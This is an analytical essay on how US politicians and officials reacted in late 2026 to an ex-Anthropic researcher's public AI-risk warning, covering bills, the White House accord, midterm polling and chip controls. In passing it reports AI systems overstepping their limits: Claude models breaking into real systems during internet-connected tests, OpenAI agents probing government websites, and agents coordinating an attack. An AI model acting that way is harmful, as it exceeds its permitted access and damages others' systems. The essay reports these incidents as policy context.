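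The letter from the ten House members shows that the two causes can be hard to separate. FedScoop says the letter was about incidents that AI companies had disclosed, and the signatories complained about how long OpenAI had taken to notice the breach. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's press release, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), puts the Hugging Face attack first but adds "subsequent warnings from leaders and researchers" at AI companies. Lieu signed the letter, as did Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Members who already had bills waiting were using a moment when their leaders might listen.

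A post could still help a bill by winning it new support. Solender's sources said the select committee had wide backing and a decent chance, although some members privately disliked it because it might take work from existing committees. Without a count of supporters from before 8 September, we can't tell how much of that backing was new.

### The breach, the essay and the election

The breach is the strongest alternative to the post as an explanation for the response in Congress, but the timing suggests it wasn't the only cause. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, and detailed reports came out on 26 August. If either had been enough, more members would probably have spoken up within a few days. The summer recess doesn't explain the delay, because Congress was also in recess on 9 September, when members posted, wrote letters and appeared on television.

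Another incident, which Anthropic disclosed in the same week as the post, is harder to rule out as a cause of the reaction in Congress. According to The Free Press Journal, it was the fourth case in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The disclosure could have alarmed members on its own, but the three earlier cases had not produced anything like September's reaction.

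The breach and the post were connected. Coxon cited the Hugging Face attack in his thread, and in his interview with Axios he pointed to recent cyber incidents as evidence for his fears. Members who had spent August reading about agents that coordinated an attack may have found him more believable than they would have a year earlier. Most likely, the breach made members receptive and the post gave them a reason to speak at the same time. If so, the post might have had very little effect in a quieter year, and without it, only members who specialise in technology might have taken up the breach.

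Amodei's essay came too late to have caused the responses of 9 to 11 September. It may have contributed to what Schumer, Trump and the ten House members wrote the following week, since a chief executive who asks for a slower pace is harder to dismiss than an employee of four months. The essay may also have been partly a response to the post. Amodei said, as quoted by paddo, that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But he could have been working on the essay for weeks and chosen to publish it when people were listening. In that case the post would have affected the essay's timing and reception more than its argument.

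The midterm election on 3 November gave Democrats a reason to attack the party in power. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender that Republicans "should be ashamed", and many of his colleagues said they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won. The election helps explain why most of the members calling for action were Democrats, but not why they did so in September, since they had the same incentive in August.

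Sam Silverman, a communications adviser who works on technology policy, offered a different explanation in Hindustan Times. He said this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. That is doubtful for the Senate, where researchers had taken part in Schumer's forums in 2023. ControlAI had also been briefing congressional offices for a year. It is more plausible that members had heard from such people in private and could safely ignore them. In September, however, reporters were asking every member for a view.

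### Whether the spread was organised

Within days, critics argued that the post was part of a campaign. Ted Cruz and David Sacks shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported on 16 September that Sacks had suggested someone "orchestrated" the resignation. Taylor Budowich, whose group supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism".

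The most detailed version of the accusation comes from an unnamed speaker in a podcast transcript, Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026). He says that Coxon's account had almost no followers or earlier posts, and that three people from groups concerned with AI risk amplified the thread in its first 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. He adds that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, funds all three groups. He also cites Musk as saying that nobody had seen an account like this gain such an audience before.

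The speaker's last piece of evidence is that *The Wall Street Journal* apparently published its article on the resignation a few minutes before the posts appeared. He infers that the newspaper had the story in advance and had agreed to hold it. That is reasonable if the times are right, but a person can contact a reporter without an organisation's help, and newspapers often agree to hold stories. The speaker also guessed that Coxon had been at Anthropic for about three months, when it was about four, so his other details need checking too.

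Calvin, Wildeford and Kokotajlo work on AI risk full-time and would probably have shared such a thread whenever they saw it. They are less likely to have all come across an almost unknown account within 15 minutes by chance. Coxon's statements could explain how they did. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that he decided on his own to leave the industry, then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly amplified him (Hindustan Times). He has also acknowledged the group chat of about ten people.

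On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires added the allegation that DEY. Ideas + Influence, a communications firm that has represented Eliezer Yudkowsky, was booking Coxon's interviews. The allegation appears in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum copy of the site's announcement. The evidence is two anonymous sources and the email of 9 September, in which the firm tried to arrange a Coxon interview.

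The more serious claim is that the firm had booked Nate Soares, a well-known campaigner, for interviews that coincided with the resignation. That would mean the firm knew about the resignation in advance. Pirate Wires attributes the claim to a single source, and RedState repeats it as fact.

Some of Coxon's denials are broader than others. When Baier asked on Fox News whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", he answered "Not at all." He told *The Washington Post* only that he had not worked with organisations to promote the announcement before he posted it, a limit that Althouse noticed. This narrower denial is compatible with the email and the group chat, but his answer to Baier is hard to reconcile with the group chat, and harder still if the firm was already arranging his interviews that day. *The Washington Post* described the accusation that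 he was a plant as having "little evidence", but that was before the Pirate Wires report.

We can be fairly sure that people Coxon knew helped spread the post, and that a professional firm tried to book at least one interview after it went viral. Nobody has shown that an organisation planned the resignation or wrote the posts. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is hostile to Coxon's allies, thinks that they ran a well-rehearsed media strategy but that Coxon's fears are sincere (Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*). Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that the Pirate Wires report does not establish that Coxon invented his warnings.

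Organised promotion would make the view count an even poorer guide to public opinion and the post's own effect harder to measure. Campaigners who knew the post was coming could have been phoning congressional offices at the same time, in which case some of the response would be due to their calls. They could also have picked a week when Congress was about to return and the breach was still in the news, so that members were unusually ready to respond to anything.

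But the post could have had influence even if its spread was organised. British politicians still received their constituents' emails, although ControlAI had organised them. Ten people in a group chat also can't account for the size of the post's audience, which depended on many others sharing it, including prominent Democrats on the first day, and on X's algorithm continuing to show it. If members of Congress reacted to a warning because it was all over social media, social media affected them, regardless of who started it.

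### The response from security officials

Only one senior security official is known to have discussed the post in public during these ten days. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a political appointee, told a defence industry conference in Washington on 10 September that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop", and described "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". His remarks appear in a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

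The post reached a top defence official within two days, about as fast as it reached most of Congress. But Michael treated it as a sign of public mood, not as information about a threat. He grouped the fear of extinction with worries about unemployment and data centres, and said the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the potential harms.

Michael also had reasons to disagree with Coxon. He had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, and was in charge of getting the armed forces to adopt AI faster. At the same conference, he said that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Trump told reporters on the same day that he had no concerns about extinction. As an appointee, Michael would have had to contradict both the president and his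 own programme to agree with Coxon, so his remarks are weak evidence of what career staff thought.

No serving career specialist seems to have commented publicly. The nearest case is Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. According to Constantin, he wrote on X that week that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. But he is a researcher who was worried about AI long before he joined the government, and he was free to speak because he had left, so his post isn't evidence that Coxon influenced anyone still at the centre.

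Members of Congress from both parties responded within a day, some with alarm and others with scepticism, and several demanded action. The one known response from the security side was a dismissal, and no agency announced a review or a change of policy because of the post. Security officials may have been less affected, but any response by career staff would probably have stayed private.

Schumer's request suggests that politicians thought the agencies knew more than they were saying. Senators who had just watched the public argument wanted a classified account of how the government tests advanced models. Social-media attention may reach security officials through Congress in this way. Even an analyst who ignored the post would have to prepare answers if senators summoned the agency.

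At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Intelligence Committee, had already called for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. In support, he said that General Joshua Rudd, head of the military's Cyber Command, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that this was an exercise in which the NSA tested its own defences.

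A security official had thus given Warner a private reason for concern three months before Coxon's post. *The Economist* quoted Warner, and people on social media turned the quotation into a claim that AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then warned on X against taking Warner's words literally, since the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. The NSA has not said what it found, so the people sharing the claim were relying on Warner's account of a private conversation.

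## Late September to December 2026: what lasted

Alarm about a public problem often fades before anyone has solved it. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) the American economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people assume that the government can fix things quickly. They gradually learn what a solution would require, including benefits that they or some powerful group would have to give up. Interest falls as people become discouraged or bored, and attention shifts to another issue. After that the problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than before the alarm. Agencies and programmes that the government created in response often survive.

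Applied to AI risk, the cycle predicts that politicians would lose interest within months of Coxon's post, mainly because of the cost of acting. The September proposals are only a partial test of this, because Congress was about to break up for the election, when most bills stall whatever the public thinks. A lack of progress in October is therefore weak evidence that alarm was fading.

Politicians also brought up the downsides sooner than Downs's account suggests. Within a week of the post, Mike Johnson and President Trump were warning about losing to China, before the public had much time to tire of the subject.

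### The September proposals

By early December none of the main proposals had become law, and none appears to have had a recorded vote or its own hearing.

| Proposal | Furthest point reached | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill | In a House committee | Little time, and a possible veto |
| Kennedy's kill-switch bill | Blocked on the Senate floor | An objection from Rand Paul |
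| Sanders and Casar's bills | In committee in both chambers | Severe terms and divided Democrats |
| Klobuchar's testing bill | Still a draft in September | Unclear |
| House select committee on AI | Under discussion | Resistance from incoming committee leaders |

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to passing a bill. On 16 September he asked the Senate to approve his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. His bill would have left companies in control of the kill switch, whereas Lieu's would let the Homeland Security secretary order a shutdown. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.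 He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

This exchange fits Downs's third stage, since a general wish for safety led to a question about who would have to comply. But only one senator raised the question, eight days after the post, so it doesn't show that the public had changed its mind. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a wider AI bill was certainly impossible before the election and probably impossible in the session after it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had found no vote scheduled for Kennedy's bill, Sanders's bill or a safety bill from Josh Hawley.

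Sanders and Casar introduced their proposal in September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was working. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order, which only required companies to report their tests. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both bills were still in committee after the election, and doubts that all Democrats would support such penalties.

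Hindustan Times reported that Amy Klobuchar was still working with Ted Cruz on 11 September on a bill that would make developers work with government experts to test their models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, doesn't include it among the model-safety bills it describes, which suggests that she had not introduced it. The election also makes Cruz a less useful partner, because Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, is expected to replace him as chair of the Commerce Committee. Cantwell has her own plan for safety standards, independent audits and compulsory incident reports.

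### The fight over a select committee

A select committee would have given Congress a single place to deal with AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January, still declined to rule it out in October. In November Semafor reported opposition from some Democrats in line to lead committees, who did not want to lose control of AI issues to a new panel, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The costs Downs describes usually fall on the public or on industry, but here they would fall on the members who decide how Congress organises itself.

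Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, is in line to lead the House science committee and named AI as one of her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Her position illustrates what a chair might lose, though nothing suggests that she was one of the objectors.

Soon after Coxon's post, Jeffries also pointed to a five-member Democratic commission on AI that had existed since the previous December and included Lofgren and Lieu. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reported that the commission's members had received unusually large financial support from AI-linked political groups, executives and investors. After the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked party leaders not to give key committees to allies of the technology companies, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy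 Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*.

The idea of a joint House and Senate committee also lost a possible advocate in the Senate leadership on 1 December, when Chris Van Hollen, who supported one, failed to unseat Chuck Schumer as Democratic leader. Schumer has not said whether he supports one. No House chair is official until 3 January, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), so Jeffries still has time to negotiate.

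House members did create something smaller in November, when Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and to respond quickly to incidents, using members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. A caucus can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor, but it could keep members informed after the public has lost interest.

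### Changes inside the bills

The alarm may have affected what bills contain more than whether they pass. Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she had drafted with the Republican Jay Obernolte. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, the new version would make companies disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones with little human involvement. Coxon had warned about this. Ro Khanna was planning a separate bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist, and Cantwell's plan would require companies to report unsafe cases.

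A rewritten clause is better evidence of influence than a speech, but this change can't be attributed to Coxon alone. Dario Amodei had published his essay on slowing down, and Democrats had won control of Congress, which gave Trahan less reason to keep her Republican co-author happy. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, so the stronger text might lose the bill some Republican votes.

Those votes will matter because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. According to National Law Review, investigations will probably come first, and Congress may be unable to pass a comprehensive law before the 2028 presidential campaign unless there is a major AI incident.

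### China, the accord and Clayton

The White House acted faster than Congress but imposed no legal restrictions on AI companies. Within three weeks of Trump's "hoax" remark, his administration had agreed to talks with China, signed an accord with six companies and put an official in charge of superintelligence.

The talks came out of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios reported that on 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Public alarm can't have caused the summit, because both governments had already planned to meet when Van Hollen called for AI talks on 9 September, but it could have moved AI up the agenda. However, American and Chinese officials had held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 without comparable public alarm. Incident channels are also common in security diplomacy,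 and the Hugging Face attack had given both governments a practical reason to want one. Advice from security and foreign-policy officials therefore seems at least as likely as public pressure to explain the talks.

The White House accord looks more like a response to the public. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to AP, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The August review, which the National Security Agency helped to design, tests what models can do, whereas the accord covers how companies supervise themselves. The accord also added few new commitments for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders had already promised to accept outside evaluators.

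The accord came five weeks before the election and let Trump respond to the alarm without changing his position on AI, which he vowed the same day never to "stifle". Security advice may also have played a part. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and no public account explains who persuaded Trump.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Trump had said he would choose someone to oversee the accord, which probably explains the timing. Clayton is a political appointee who spent most of his career as a financial lawyer and once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, so his appointment is poor evidence that intelligence analysts had asked for a new body. It could still affect their work, because staff who ignored the September argument may now have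 to answer their director's questions about it. Downs would expect a body like this to outlive the alarm, though that may be less likely because Clayton already had a full-time job.

### What the midterm exit poll measured

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters said the issue was "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% said it was a "major" factor. Many people cited the combined 56% as a mandate to regulate AI.

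The issue is harder to identify, because news reports paraphrase the question instead of quoting it. Nazzaro and Frazin say it was about data centres. Crowell & Moring and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* say "AI and data centers", and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says "AI data centers". The last version would be only about buildings. A voter worried about electricity bills and a voter worried about extinction would give the same answer to a question about "AI and data centers".

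The reports of the 56% figure are also probably not independent. Talking Points Memo's *Americans Brought Their Righteous Anger Toward Big Tech Oligarchs and Data Centers* attributes the figure to a CNBC poll, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. American networks have often shared exit polls, so these reports may all describe one survey.

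The exit poll figure looks large because voters could name any number of major factors. When an NBC poll in October asked for the single most important issue facing the country, only 3% chose AI data centres. Reason replies that nobody would have chosen them in 2024, and that many voters who chose the cost of living were partly thinking of electricity prices. That is a good argument that data centres mattered in the election, but it makes the exit poll even less useful as a measure of concern about AI catastrophe.

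An August survey of 1,000 adults asked people to explain their opposition to data centres in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, though only some of them can have been thinking about catastrophic risk. The survey came before Coxon's post, so that share may have risen by November. CBS found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good also opposed having a data centre nearby, so views of data centres and of AI aren't entirely separate.

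The results don't show how much the issue helped Democrats. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day had records favouring rapid AI adoption. This means little unless we know how many winning Republicans had similar records. According to Reason, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because their Republican opponents had also turned against data centres.

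### How many ballot measures passed

Voters in some places also decided directly on data centres, and the published totals conflict. Crowell & Moring say voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict them, while Landes says about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45.

The most complete count of local votes on data centres comes from Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on 3 November and sided against data centres in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large developments.

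The figure of 33 is an unfinished count from election night. Engadget reported early the next morning that 33 measures had gone against data centres and six more were heading that way. Adding Harwood and the five places that had reported nothing gives 45. Engadget's source, Redbud Consulting's tracker *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), sorts results into "restrict" and "allow" whatever the wording of the question. Only 27 limits passed nationwide, so the 33 must include some defeats of measures that favoured data centres. It isn't clear why Engadget's total was 45, since The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* used the same tracker and gave 41, which matches the final count.

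The figure "more than 40" is correct only for the whole year and only if it includes the defeats. In *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, McCauley (2026) counted 46 results against data centres by 13 November, with four more votes due in December.

Many of these measures were modest. Nine of the 41 in November were advisory, and several others applied only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts of electricity or lasted only 180 days. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that voters were deciding on power, land, noise and who approves a project. A town can ban a data centre without slowing AI development if the company builds elsewhere.

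Congress responded to this concern more readily than to warnings about extinction. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) predicted in late September that the only AI measure with a chance before the election was a weak one on electricity costs. On 9 November, shortly after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from higher bills caused by data centres.

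### Chip controls and the Nvidia scandal

The strongest push for legislation at the end of the year concerned advanced chips, which China needs to train AI models. It began with a finding by US intelligence officials, which *The New York Times* reported on 29 October, that a former executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped get restricted chips to China.

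Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by May. The department then restricted trade with Megaspeed and six other companies, and lawmakers revised several bills to attach them to the annual defence bill. One of the revised bills would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

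Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. In September Johnson had opposed regulating AI quickly because it might help China, but concern about China was now a reason to regulate. The bill also gave supporters a practical advantage, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and presidents are reluctant to veto it. The kill-switch bills had no similar bill to be attached to. National Law Review included chip controls among the measures with the best chance of becoming law, though Congress had not passed them by the start of December.

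Security committees had information that other members of Congress lacked. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the committee's regular briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to question Huang about how chips had reached China. The committee's Republican chair still kept it out of the interviews, according to The New Republic's *Republicans Block Key Intelligence Leaders From Jensen Huang Hearing*.

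But the case doesn't show that security advice works without publicity. Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, yet Commerce restricted trade with the company only in November 2026, less than four weeks after the newspaper story. Officials already had the private evidence, and press attention seems to have made it harder to wait. The contrast with September may therefore owe more to a specific accusation, a foreign rival and a bill that was ready to carry the new rules than to public attention.

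### Whether attention to AI risk fell

Nobody appears to have published a continuous count of social-media posts, news articles or congressional remarks about AI risk from September to December. Without one, we can't tell when interest peaked or how far it fell. Bolden cites an estimate that AI came up in 40% of congressional races, but that figure would include arguments about jobs and electricity.

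*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) contains the best available record of congressional attention, a list of planned investigations kept up to date until 1 December. Of its four newest entries, two concerned Nvidia, one concerned Google's AI in schools, and one concerned the Department of Homeland Security's use of technology. Casar, who had introduced the ban on superintelligence, led the letter about Google. The list covers only what members said they would investigate. It can show what interested them in late November, but without a similar list from September it can't show whether attention declined.

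Other evidence suggests that some members had not moved on. House Democratic committee leaders asked five AI companies to tell Congress within 48 hours of detecting a safety incident or a system acting against its developers' intentions. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. Downs's prediction seems partly right for politicians in general, who by November were talking more about data centres and chips than about extinction. It fits less well for the members who already worked on AI, who used the autumn to rewrite their bills and recruit colleagues. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January.
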